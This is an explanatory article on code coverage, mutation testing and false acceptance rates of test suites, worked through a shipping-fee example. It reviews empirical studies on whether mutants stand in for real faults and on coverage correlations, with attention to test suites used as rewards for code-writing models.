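# Mutation Testing and Coverage as Measures of How Tightly Tests Constrain Code

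## What coverage, mutation scores and differential testing measure

Code coverage and mutation testing are two ways to judge a program's tests. Coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests run. Mutation testing makes copies of the program, puts one small deliberate error into each copy, and counts the copies on which a test fails. A related technique, differential testing, runs two or more programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. All three come from software engineering, where programmers want to know whether their tests would catch a mistake. They matter in machine learning because developers now train code-writing language models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests, and a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

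A metric that is good at finding gaps in a test suite may be useless for predicting the rate at which wrong programs will pass it. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) lists questions that testers would like to answer, including which tests to add to a suite and which of two suites will find more faults. The first requires a metric that finds gaps, and the second requires one that ranks suites correctly. Anyone who uses a suite as a reward needs to predict the rate at which wrong programs will pass. None of the listed questions is about this rate, since a software team usually has one program to test and not a stream of thousands of candidates.

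### Tests, oracles and verifiers

A test runs a program on an input and checks the result. A test suite is a set of tests. The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the result is right, usually an assertion or an expected output. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. They define an oracle as a partial function from a record of what a tester did and observed to "true" or "false". The function is partial because it may give no verdict on some behaviour.

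Barr and colleagues judge an oracle against a hypothetical ground truth G that always gives the right answer. An oracle O is sound if O(x) implies G(x) for every record x, meaning it accepts only correct behaviour. It is complete if G(x) implies O(x) for every x, meaning it accepts all correct behaviour. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

The verifier here is a test suite, which accepts a candidate program if it passes every test and rejects it otherwise. A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes the suite, and a false rejection is a correct program that fails it. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives.

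A test suite with sound oracles can still accept wrong programs, because it runs each program on only a handful of inputs. False acceptances therefore have two causes, untested inputs and checks that are too lax. False rejections come from checks that are mistaken or too strict. For example, if two routes tie for shortest, a test that accepts only one of them will reject correct programs. Adding a test with a correct oracle can reduce false acceptances without adding false rejections, but adding one with a wrong expected value can cause correct programs to be rejected.

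Expected values often come from a reference solution, a program that the testers consider correct. Differential testing uses a second program directly as the oracle. Groce and colleagues remark that the easiest way to check a file system is to run it against another, correct one. The technique measures disagreement between the programs, so it misses any error that both make.

### Coverage

For example, a shop might charge 5 for delivery, and nothing on orders of 50 or more. Its function shipping(total) takes the order total as a whole number and returns the delivery fee. A programmer might write it to set the fee to 5, change the fee to 0 if the total is at least 50, and then return the fee.

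Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. One test with a total of 60 executes every statement of this version and scores 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests execute at least once. The same test scores 50%, because the comparison is true but never false. A second test with a total of 20 brings branch coverage to 100%. Groce and colleagues observe that these two measures are almost the only ones working programmers use.

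The exception is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which the US Federal Aviation Administration expects of the most critical airborne software, classed as "level A" in the aviation guidance document DO-178B. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain the requirement in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. For each condition in a decision, MC/DC requires a pair of tests showing that the condition by itself can change the outcome. Suppose the shop gives free delivery only if the customer is a member *and* the total is at least 50. A member with a total of 60 and a non-member with a total of 20 produce both outcomes of the decision and both values of each condition, but the results would be the same if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". To satisfy MC/DC, the suite needs the member with a total of 60, a member with a total of 20 and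 a non-member with a total of 60. Either of the last two tests would give a different result if "and" were replaced by "or". For a decision with n independent conditions, n + 1 tests can be enough, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ (11 tests against 1,024 for ten conditions).

None of these measures involves the oracle. Coverage measures only whether code ran, "regardless of how well its behavior has been checked" (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*). Deleting the assertions from the two shipping tests leaves branch coverage at 100%, but the suite will then accept any program that does not crash.

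People still use coverage, reasonably, because it provides a number even when every test passes. A suite is hardest to assess then, because the program may be good or the tests may be weak. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, and that this contributed to the reliance on coverage in aviation.

### How mutants are made and killed

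Mutation testing also takes the oracle into account. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, a review by Jia and Harman based on more than 390 papers, traces the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, and a mutation operator is a rule for making such changes, such as "replace *and* with *or*". Mothra, an early system for the programming language Fortran, had 22 operators. Google's system, which Petrović and colleagues describe, has five: replacing arithmetic operators, replacing logical connectors, replacing relational operators (such as "less than"), inserting unary operators (such as a minus sign) and removing a block of statements.

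The original program must first pass the test suite. The tester then runs the suite on each mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise, the mutant survives. A surviving mutant shows the tester a specific change to the code that no test detected.

A test exposes a fault, whether planted or real, only if it meets the four conditions listed in *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018). The test must reach the faulty code (reachability), the fault must corrupt the program's state (infection), the corruption must travel to the output (propagation), and the oracle must check the part of the output that is wrong (revealability). According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), the model began with the first three conditions, and Li and Offutt added revealability.

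Suppose "at least 50" in the shipping function becomes "more than 50". A test with a total of 60 reaches the comparison, but the comparison is true in both versions, so no error occurs. With a total of 50, the comparison is false where it should be true, which corrupts the state. That error may still not affect the output. If the test checks a customer's final bill, and the checkout waives delivery charges for staff, the bill for a staff order of 50 is the same in both versions. Even if the wrong fee does reach the output, a test that checks only that the fee is not negative will still pass.

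Papers differ on how many steps a kill requires. Weak mutation testing requires only the first two. Strong mutation testing also requires the difference to reach the output, but its definitions vary. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) requires the first three steps, whereas *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* requires all four. Jia and Harman count a mutant as killed when its result differs from the original's on some test input, whether or not the tester's oracle detects the difference. Under their definition, a suite with no assertions can kill many mutants even though no test ever fails. The stricter definition, which requires a test to fail, is therefore the relevant one for a verifier that accepts or rejects programs.

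If a test suite kills K of M mutants, its raw mutation score is K/M. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. If E of the M mutants are equivalent in this way, the normalised score is K/(M − E). Jia and Harman introduce the subject with the raw score and give the normalised score as the formal definition.

### The shipping example in full

The first two tests of the shipping function f, f(60) = 0 and f(20) = 5, give full branch coverage. The eight mutants below are listed with their return values at four totals, for which the original returns 0, 5, 0 and 5.

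| Change | f(60) | f(20) | f(50) | f(49) | First test to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at least 50" becomes "more than 50" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | f(50) = 0 |
| "at least 50" becomes "less than 50" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | f(60) = 0 |
| 50 becomes 49 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | f(49) = 5 |
| 50 becomes 51 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | f(50) = 0 |
| 0 becomes 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | f(60) = 0 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | f(20) = 5 |
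| condition always true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f(20) = 5 |
| condition always false | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | f(60) = 0 |

The two original tests kill five of the eight mutants, a score of 62.5%. The three that survive all misplace the boundary by one, which shows that the boundary needs a test. Adding f(50) = 0 and f(49) = 5 kills them and raises the score to 100%. Branch coverage is 100% with or without these added tests, so it could not have revealed that they were missing.

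A program that wrongly returns 0 when the total is 30, but is otherwise correct, passes all four tests. The suite has full branch coverage and a perfect mutation score, but it misses this error because no mutant on the list contained it.

Coverage might have helped expose this error, but only if someone had measured it on the incorrect program. If that program's condition were "total is at least 50, or total equals 30", the four tests would make the decision come out both true and false, so branch coverage would still be complete. MC/DC would require a test in which "total equals 30" is true and determines the outcome. Only a test with a total of 30 does this, and it would expose the error. But testers who prepare a suite in advance can measure coverage only on the reference solution, which doesn't check whether the total equals 30.

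The example also contains duplicate mutants, which affect real mutation scores too. For whole numbers, "more than 50" and "at least 51" are the same condition, so two of the mutants are the same program counted twice. Counting them once changes the first suite's score to five out of seven, or 71%, although neither the suite nor the function has changed.

The choice of operators can also change which suite looks better. A suite with totals 60 and 20 and a boundary suite with totals 50 and 49 each have two tests and full branch coverage. The boundary suite kills all eight mutants and looks clearly better. But if the list is replaced with the five mutants that come from swapping "at least" for each of the other relational operators (more than, less than, at most, equal to, not equal to), each suite kills four. The boundary suite misses "equal to 50", but the suite with totals 60 and 20 catches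 it because that mutant charges for delivery on an order of 60.

### Equivalent mutants

Suppose a ninth mutant changes "at least 50" to "more than 49". The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so the mutant returns the same result as the original on every input and no test can kill it. The four-test suite then has a raw score of 8/9, about 89%, and a normalised score of 8/8. A test could kill the mutant if the shop allowed totals such as 49.50, because the mutant would give free delivery on that order and the original would not.

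Arithmetic is enough to show equivalence for a function this small, but equivalence is undecidable for programs in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that problem unsolvable. For an arbitrary program R, we can write a function that runs R for n steps and returns 1 if R has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. A mutant that always returns 0 is equivalent to this function exactly when R never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also always decide halting.

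In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) prove that an automatic method of generating inputs that separate a program from every non-equivalent program in some set would make equivalence within that set decidable. To check whether two programs are equivalent, one could generate the inputs and run both programs on them. The programs are equivalent if and only if all the results agree. They conclude that testers have to choose carefully which set of programs they want to rule out.

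In practice, the difficulty of identifying equivalent mutants makes the mutation score uncertain. Tools can recognise some of them, for instance when a compiler turns the mutant and the original into identical machine code, and people can inspect others by hand. Suppose a suite kills 80 of 100 mutants and nobody has examined the 20 survivors. The normalised score then lies between 80%, if none of the survivors are equivalent, and 100%, if all of them are.

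### The false acceptance rate

A single quantity connects the mutation score to the use of a suite as a reward. Let D be a source of candidate programs. The false acceptance rate is

a = P(passes | wrong, drawn from D),

the probability that a program passes the suite, given that it is wrong and comes from D. A suite has no false acceptance rate of its own, only one for each source.

If D is a uniform draw from a program's non-equivalent mutants, every draw is a wrong program, so a is the share of those mutants that survive. The normalised mutation score is then exactly 1 − a. For the eight shipping mutants, a is 3/8 with the two-test suite and 0 with the four-test suite. Coverage has no similar relation to a, because it is calculated without using any wrong programs.

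When a suite's results are used as the reward for training a model, D is the policy, meaning the model being trained, which generates the candidate programs. If half of a policy's wrong programs give free delivery at 30 and the other half always return 5, the four-test suite accepts the first half and rejects the second, so a is 0.5 even though the suite has a perfect mutation score. Training also makes rewarded programs more frequent, including wrong ones that pass, so a can rise while the suite and its mutation score stay the same.

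What a developer sees is the set of accepted programs, and the share of wrong ones among them depends on more than a. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, all of them pass, and a = 0.1. Out of 100 candidates, 20 correct ones pass, and so do 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The wrong share of what the suite accepts is 0.08/0.28, about 29%. In general, if p is the share of correct candidates and r the false rejection rate, that share is

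(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − r)].

A false acceptance rate of 10% is tolerable on easy tasks. If 80% of candidates are correct, only about 2% of accepted programs are wrong. On hard tasks, where 2% of candidates are correct, the same rate makes about 83% of accepted programs wrong. False rejections raise the wrong share further. With 20% of candidates correct, for example, a suite that also rejected a quarter of the correct programs would raise the wrong share from 29% to about 35%.

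### The two founding assumptions

A mutation score measures how well a test suite detects mutants, but testers care about other errors. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) introduced two assumptions meant to link detecting mutants to detecting those errors.

One assumption is that programmers are competent, meaning that they write programs that are, in the paper's words, "close to being correct". Budd and colleagues call this the competent programmer hypothesis and state it precisely: either the program P is correct, or some program in a set of programs close to P is. Under this assumption, testing resembles proof by elimination. Suppose P passes a suite with correct oracles, and for every program in the set that behaves differently from P, the suite includes an input on which the two give different outputs. If P were wrong, the set would contain a correct program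 Q, and P would fail the test on an input where it differs from Q. Since P passed every test, it is correct, provided that the hypothesis holds for P and that set.

The evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is mixed. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) reviews two early studies of single projects, which classed about 20% and about 85% of faults as simple. Gopinath and colleagues later counted the words and symbols that bug fixes changed in more than 4,000 open-source projects, and found that most faulty versions differed substantially from the correct ones. Stein and colleagues object that many entries in bug trackers are not bugs, and that one mutation can alter several symbols. They tested the hypothesis on 397 confirmed bugs from five Java projects by searching for a chain of mutations that would turn the repaired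 code back into the faulty code. They conclude that the hypothesis seems to hold, but that the usual mutation operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs, chiefly because they do not add method calls or blocks of code.

The assumption is also harder to defend when a test suite is used as a verifier. Budd and colleagues mutate the program whose correctness is in doubt, whereas a verifier's designers mutate the reference solution, and the candidates come from elsewhere. A candidate can be one small mistake away from a correct program that uses a different method, and so be far from every mutant of the reference.

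The other assumption is the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues argue that tests that uncover simple errors "are also effective in uncovering much more complex errors". Without this effect, testers would need mutants with two or more changes, and the number of possible mutants grows rapidly with each added change. Jia and Harman report that Jefferson Offutt later split the idea into two versions, one about complex faults in general and the other only about complex mutants, which are programs with several mutations at once. In both versions, a suite that detects all the simple cases detects a high percentage of the complex ones, so some complex errors will go undetected even if coupling holds.

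Budd and colleagues prove that coupling holds for a restricted class of decision tables, which are programs that look up a combination of yes/no conditions and perform the listed actions. Each rule in a table requires "yes", "no" or "don't care" for every condition, and a mutant changes one "don't care" into "yes" or "no". If exactly one rule applies to each input and no two rules have the same actions, tests that use every rule at least once and kill all the non-equivalent mutants distinguish the program from every other such table with the same conditions and actions.

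The theorem fails without the requirement of distinct actions, as their counterexample shows. One table has four conditions and chooses its action by whether the first and third conditions differ. A second table does the same with the second and fourth. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to kill every mutant of the first table. The second table gives the right answer on all eight and the wrong answer on the other eight, so a suite with a perfect mutation score accepts a program that fails on half of all inputs. Ordinary programming languages are far less restricted than decision tables, and no proof establishes how often coupling holds for them. Researchers have had to measure this in experiments, using faults that programmers actually made.

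## Whether mutants stand in for real faults: Defects4J and 1,502 bugs at Google

The first experiments on the coupling effect compared mutants with other mutants. According to *The Theory of Composite Faults* by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, both Lipton and colleagues and Jefferson Offutt found that tests sufficient to kill single mutants also killed up to 99% of programs with two mutations, and 99% of a sample of programs with three.

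Gopinath and colleagues offer an explanation for why a test that detects a fault by itself usually still detects it when other faults are present. Suppose a program passes a value through one function and then another, and each function has a fault. A test that exposes the first fault by itself sends a wrong value into the second function. The second fault hides the first only if it turns that wrong value into the right output. If the second function has n possible outputs and every faulty version of it is equally likely, the chance of this is 1/n, which is tiny for a function that returns a whole number but one half for a function that returns yes or no. In 25 real projects, tests that detected a fault by itself still detected it in combination with others more than 99% of the time.

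These results show that faults rarely hide one another. They leave open whether mutants resemble the mistakes that programmers make.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults in Space, a 5,905-line C program from the European Space Agency. People had found 38 faults in Space during testing and use. The researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the faulty versions and on a tenth of the program's 11,379 mutants. On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

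On this program, the average mutation score was almost the same as the average fault detection rate. Individual suites detected between 65% and 82% of the mutants, but between 53% and 97% of the faults. The two rates also differed on seven smaller programs with hand-planted faults. On one of them, Replace, the suites detected 93% of the mutants but only 67% of the faults. Andrews and colleagues think the planted faults were unusually hard to detect, since the people who prepared those programs had discarded 38% of their original faults as too easy to detect.

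### 357 faults in five Java programs

The Space experiment is thin evidence because it covers only one program with real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) report in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation score and fault detection.

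Just and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with five open-source Java programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. They searched the programs' histories and found 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. In 836 cases, the code compiled both before and after the fix. In 437 of these, at least one test failed because of the fault and passed once the developers had repaired it. Many fixes also contained new features or tidying, so the researchers isolated the repair by hand, and managed this for 357 faults. The first version of the Defects4J database, which Just, Jalali and Ernst describe in *Defects4J* (2014), also holds 357 bugs from five programs.

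For each fault, the researchers built pairs of test suites that differ in a single test. The weaker suite passes on the faulty program, while the stronger suite has one new or improved test, called a triggering test, that fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. This copies what developers usually do when they discover a bug. Some faults had several triggering tests, so there were 480 pairs.

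The researchers then made 230,000 mutants of the repaired programs by replacing constants and operators, changing branch conditions and deleting statements. They counted a fault as coupled if a triggering test killed at least one mutant that the weaker suite had missed.

Suppose the old tests for the shipping function in the previous section use totals of 60 and 20, and the programmer typed "more than 50" instead of "at least 50". The triggering test is f(50) = 0. It kills two mutants of the repaired function that the old tests missed, so the fault is coupled. If the fault is instead free delivery on a total of 30, the triggering test is f(30) = 5. This test kills no new mutants, so the fault is uncoupled.

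By this definition, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. Coverage accounts for part of the result, because a test that runs new code will usually kill some of the mutants there. Just and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pairs in which the triggering test ran no new statements:

| Effect of the triggering test on statement coverage | Pairs | Pairs in which the mutation score rose | New mutants killed, on average |
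|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage increased | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |
| Coverage stayed the same | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |

Mutation testing detected most of the improvements that statement coverage missed, but the difference was often only one or two mutants. Those mutants came disproportionately from replacing conditional and relational operators and from deleting statements.

The sample is biased because all five programs were well tested and the study included a fault only if a test reproduced it. The 73% may not apply to faults that are difficult to test for.

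### 1,502 urgent bugs at Google

Petrović and colleagues carried out a similar study on bugs that Google's developers had given a high priority. They searched the company's code for changes from the previous six months described as fixes for such bugs, and found 1,765. They dropped 41 because the code would not build and another 222 because the fix affected too many tests to be practical to analyze. This left 1,502 bugs, about half in C++, a third in Java and the rest in Python and Go.

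Google's mutation system normally makes one mutant per line. For this study, the researchers changed it to make every mutant its operators allowed on the lines affected by each fix, except those its filters reject as unhelpful. They did this for both the faulty and the repaired code and got almost 400,000 mutants.

A mutant counted as coupled to a bug if it existed in the code both before and after the fix, and only the tests that exposed the bug could kill it. Such a mutant survives the tests that existed before the fix and is killed by the new test added with it. If the system had run on the faulty code, it could have shown the developer this surviving mutant, and the developer might have written the missing test.

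The researchers found a coupled mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%. Existing tests covered the changes that introduced the bugs, so a coverage report would not have helped.

The fairer comparison is with the 59% of test pairs in which coverage stayed the same, since Google's bugs were all in covered code, although this result seems closer to the 73% from the Java programs. The difference may come from how the two teams handled fixes. Just and colleagues removed unrelated changes, whereas Petrović and colleagues deliberately kept changes of every size, and the median change affected about 46 lines in three files. If a change fixes a bug and also adds a feature with its own tests, those tests may kill mutants unrelated to the bug.

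### The faults that mutants miss

Both teams examined uncoupled faults by hand and sorted them by why no mutant matched. Just and colleagues examined all 95 of theirs, and Petrović and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 from their 459.

| Reason | Java programs | Google |
|---|---|---|
| An existing operator is too weak | 25 (26%) | 14 (28%) |
| An operator is missing | 7 (7%) | 13 (26%) |
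| No obvious operator would work | 63 (66%) | 23 (46%) |

The weak operators are limited in similar ways in both studies. Tools that delete statements usually skip "return", "break" and "continue", because removing them often produces code that does not compile or never stops. But forgetting one of these statements is a common bug. Other bugs these operators miss include passing two arguments in the wrong order and searching for the first dot in a name instead of the last.

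The main gap in Google's mutation operators was bugs in which the programmer used the wrong name, for example calling one function instead of another. An operator that swaps names could imitate these bugs, but it could also create many more mutants. Petrović and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing each function call with every alternative of the right type more than quadrupled the number of mutants.

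The faults in the last group are the hardest to address. In 37 of the 63 Java cases, the algorithm was wrong, and the developers had to change or rewrite it. Another seven were code that should not have been there, like the rule that gives free delivery at 30. One programmer checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which fails when the product of two non-zero numbers overflows or underflows to zero. Google's examples include subtle configuration errors and mistakes in high-level specifications. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing can help check whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm.

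### Why Google does not compute a score

In the Google data, the tests killed either all or none of the mutants in more than 90% of the lines that had several. The 400,000 mutants therefore amount to far fewer separate checks, and a mutation score gives extra weight to lines that happen to produce many mutants. For example, if one line has nine mutants, all killed, and another has one, which survives, the score is 90%, whereas it would be 50% with one mutant per line.

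Petrović and colleagues take this redundancy as support for showing developers at most one mutant per line. But mutants on the same line aren't always redundant. In the shipping function, tests with totals of 60 and 20 kill the mutant "less than 50" but not "more than 50", which is on the same line. If the system picked "less than 50", the developer wouldn't learn that the boundary needed a test.

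Google doesn't compute a mutation score, partly because that would require running tests on every mutant, and the company already runs about 500 million tests a day on 60,000 code changes. Developers also find a score hard to act on. They can't tell from a score of 83% which test to write, whereas a surviving mutant gives them something specific to test.

The system therefore shows surviving mutants during code review, next to the coverage results. It mutates only changed lines that tests already cover, skips code such as logging statements, and shows at most seven mutants per file. It chooses mutation operators partly by whether similar mutants survived in the past and whether developers found them useful. Because the system does not choose mutants at random, the share of them that tests kill would be a poor estimate of the share that tests would kill among all mutants.

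There is some evidence that showing mutants to developers improves their tests. Over six years and almost 15 million mutants, developers wrote more tests for files in which they had seen more mutants (a rank correlation of 0.9), and new mutants in those files survived less often (−0.50). Testing did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage results. Projects chose whether to use the system, so this was not a randomised experiment, but the researchers checked several other explanations, such as larger code changes, and rejected them.

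### Mutants written by language models

Fixed operators miss many kinds of fault, so researchers have tried using language models to write mutants instead. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 851 Java bugs, 605 from a later version of Defects4J and 246 from programming contests. For each bug, they checked whether a tool could produce at least one mutant that failed the tests that reveal the bug.

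The rule-based tools PIT and Major did this for 40% and 67% of the bugs. With a prompt that included six examples of real bugs, GPT-4o did so for 90% and DeepSeek-V3 for 91%. The choice of model and prompt made a large difference. StarChat, a small model, reached only 39% with the same prompt.

The models may have seen the Defects4J bugs in training, because these date from 2006 to 2019. The contest bugs date from March to June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends in 2023. On the contest bugs, GPT-4o succeeded for 208 of 246 (85%) and Major for 138 (56%), so memorisation does not explain the whole advantage.

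These figures are not comparable with the 73% and 70% from the earlier studies, because Wang and colleagues count a mutant even if the older tests would also have killed it, which is an easier standard to meet. On a stricter measure, the models have little or no advantage. About 10% of the mutants from each rule-based tool failed exactly the same tests as the real bug, compared with 7% for GPT-4o and 11% for DeepSeek-V3. The models' mutants were also less likely to compile. 78% of DeepSeek-V3's did, compared with 97% of Major's.

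*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* covers four tools and concludes that a mutant can look like a real fault without behaving like one. The number of mutants also matters. In *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection*, IBIR, a tool that uses hand-written fault patterns, revealed about 90% of the Defects4J faults considered and PIT revealed 73%, but IBIR made twice as many mutants. PIT's result is far above the 40% that Wang and colleagues report for it, so these percentages depend heavily on the set-up.

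Meta uses mutants written by a language model to decide which tests to add. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, ACH. It starts from a written description of a concern, in this case privacy, based on past bugs. Llama 3.1 70B then adds a bug of that kind to a piece of code, and ACH keeps the mutant if it compiles and passes all existing tests. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original and, if not, tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

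From 10,795 Android classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and wrote 571 new tests. Almost half of these tests, 277, ran no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but of the tests they rated, they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Their approval is evidence that the tests were useful, but not that they catch real privacy bugs.

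The mutants would have made a poor basis for a mutation score, because many would count as survivors without changing what the code does. A quarter of the 9,095 were identical to the original code. In a sample of 381 others that the researchers checked by hand, 93 differed only by a misleading comment, such as one describing a bug that was not there. Such mutants do little harm at Meta, because engineers see only tests that have killed a mutant.

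*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives the model the existing tests along with the code, so that it can target faults the tests miss. The researchers checked the surviving mutants against the larger test suites of EvalPlus, a benchmark of short programming problems. Without the tests, the model's yield of confirmed bugs was 12.2% and 23.0% in two comparisons, against 4.4% and 5.7% for mutmut, a rule-based tool. Giving the model the tests produced a much higher yield than either, but the bugs were about as subtle, failing a similar share of the larger suites' tests.

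*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) reports from experiments on the cloud software OpenStack that a model can imitate faults for which nobody has written an operator, but it may change several things at once, and its faults are not automatically representative or reproducible. If a model writes new mutants for each test suite, the suites' scores are not comparable.

### From coupling to a detection rate

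Coupling is a good reason to look at surviving mutants. For about 70% of the Google bugs, a developer could have used a surviving mutant to find the missing test before the bug caused trouble. But this 70% is only the share of bugs that have a related mutant. Neither study can provide a detection rate, the share of bugs that tests catch, because both include only faults that earlier tests had missed.

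Killing a coupled mutant does not guarantee catching the fault either. Suppose the shipping function's only test is f(60) = 0, and the function wrongly gives free delivery at 30. The triggering test, f(30) = 5, kills the mutant whose condition is always true, so the fault counts as coupled. But a developer who saw that mutant beforehand could have written f(20) = 5, which kills the mutant and misses the fault. Coupling also depends on the existing tests, since the same fault was uncoupled when the suite already included f(20) = 5.

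A mutation score also depends on where the mutants come from. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the developers' tests killed 52% of Major's mutants and 75% of DeepSeek-V3's. The tests and programs were the same, so at most one of these scores could equal the tests' detection rate for any given set of faults.

Finally, catching a real bug may barely change the mutation score. Just and colleagues had an average of about 640 mutants for each repaired program. Adding a triggering test that ran no new statements killed about two more of them, which would raise the score by roughly 0.3 percentage points, say from 80.0% to 80.3%.

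## Whether higher scores mean more faults found: the dispute over suite size

A large test suite usually covers more code, kills more mutants and finds more faults than a small one, so the three measures rise together even if coverage and mutation scores provide no information beyond the number of tests. Suppose there are 100 suites of 10 tests, each with a mutation score of 40%, and 100 suites of 100 tests, each with a score of 80%. If 20 of the small suites and 90 of the large ones find a certain bug, the correlation between the score and finding the bug is 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the score can't help someone choose between two suites of the same size, because both have the same score.

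Researchers can control for size by comparing only suites with the same number of tests, but since 2014 they have disagreed about whether this removes a distortion or creates one.

### Coverage in 31,000 random suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs with between 628 and 7,947 tests each. From each program's tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests), skipping any size for which the program had too few tests, for a total of 31,000 suites.

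They measured statement coverage, decision coverage (also called branch coverage) and modified condition coverage. The last is stricter than MC/DC because it requires every combination of true and false values for a decision's conditions.

To measure effectiveness, they made mutants with the tool PIT and ran the suites on them. They treated every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent, which removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the program. They then calculated two scores for each suite:

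- The raw score is the share of all the remaining mutants that the suite kills. They describe it as a measure of breadth.
- The "normalised" score is the share killed among only those mutants whose code the suite runs. They describe it as a measure of depth.

This second score differs from the normalised mutation score defined earlier, which excludes only equivalent mutants, so "breadth" and "depth" are clearer names for the two scores here. Suppose suite A covers 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those, while suite B covers 60% and kills 70%. B has more breadth because it kills 42% of all mutants, against 40% for A, but A has more depth because it kills a larger share of the mutants it covers.

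For the correlations, Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's τ, which depends only on rankings. It takes every pair of suites and subtracts the share of pairs that coverage and effectiveness rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order. A τ of 0.94 means that the two rankings agree on 97% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half, as they would by chance. With suites of all sizes pooled, statement coverage had these correlations with the two scores:

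| Program | Lines of Java | Tests | τ with breadth | τ with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (Microsoft documents) | 283,845 | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 724,089 | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 178,018 | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 125,659 | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 80,462 | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Controlling for size lowered the correlation in every case. The correlation with breadth was then generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7 on the study's scale), and the correlation with depth was generally below 0.4. Results varied widely between programs. For Joda Time, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with breadth fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size, which is still high enough to be useful.

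The type of coverage made almost no difference, because the three types ranked the suites in nearly the same order (τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between any two). Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation requirement for MC/DC may therefore raise costs without necessarily improving quality. Their data supports this only weakly, since the requirement is for complete coverage and their random suites rarely reached very high coverage.

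They conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target. They also suggest that the mutation score may be a good substitute, but their experiment could not test this because both of its measures of effectiveness were mutation scores and it included no real bugs. A mutation score would have correlated perfectly with effectiveness by definition.

The correlation with coverage also depends on whether effectiveness is measured as breadth or depth. Breadth equals depth multiplied by the share of mutants that the suite covers, so some correlation between coverage and breadth is built in. A mutation-testing researcher's blog post, *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?*, describes the opposite problem with depth. If tests kill every non-equivalent mutant they reach, every suite made of them has a depth of 100%, so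 coverage cannot correlate with depth, even though each newly covered line brings newly killed mutants.

### One suite from each of hundreds of projects

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. After dropping projects that would not build, failed their own tests or took over an hour, they had both statement coverage and mutation scores for 232. They used each project's own test suite in full and generated a second set of suites with Randoop, which builds random sequences of calls, using the results of earlier calls to guide later ones.

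| Coverage type | R², developers' suites | τ, developers' suites | R², Randoop suites | τ, Randoop suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Branch | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Path | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

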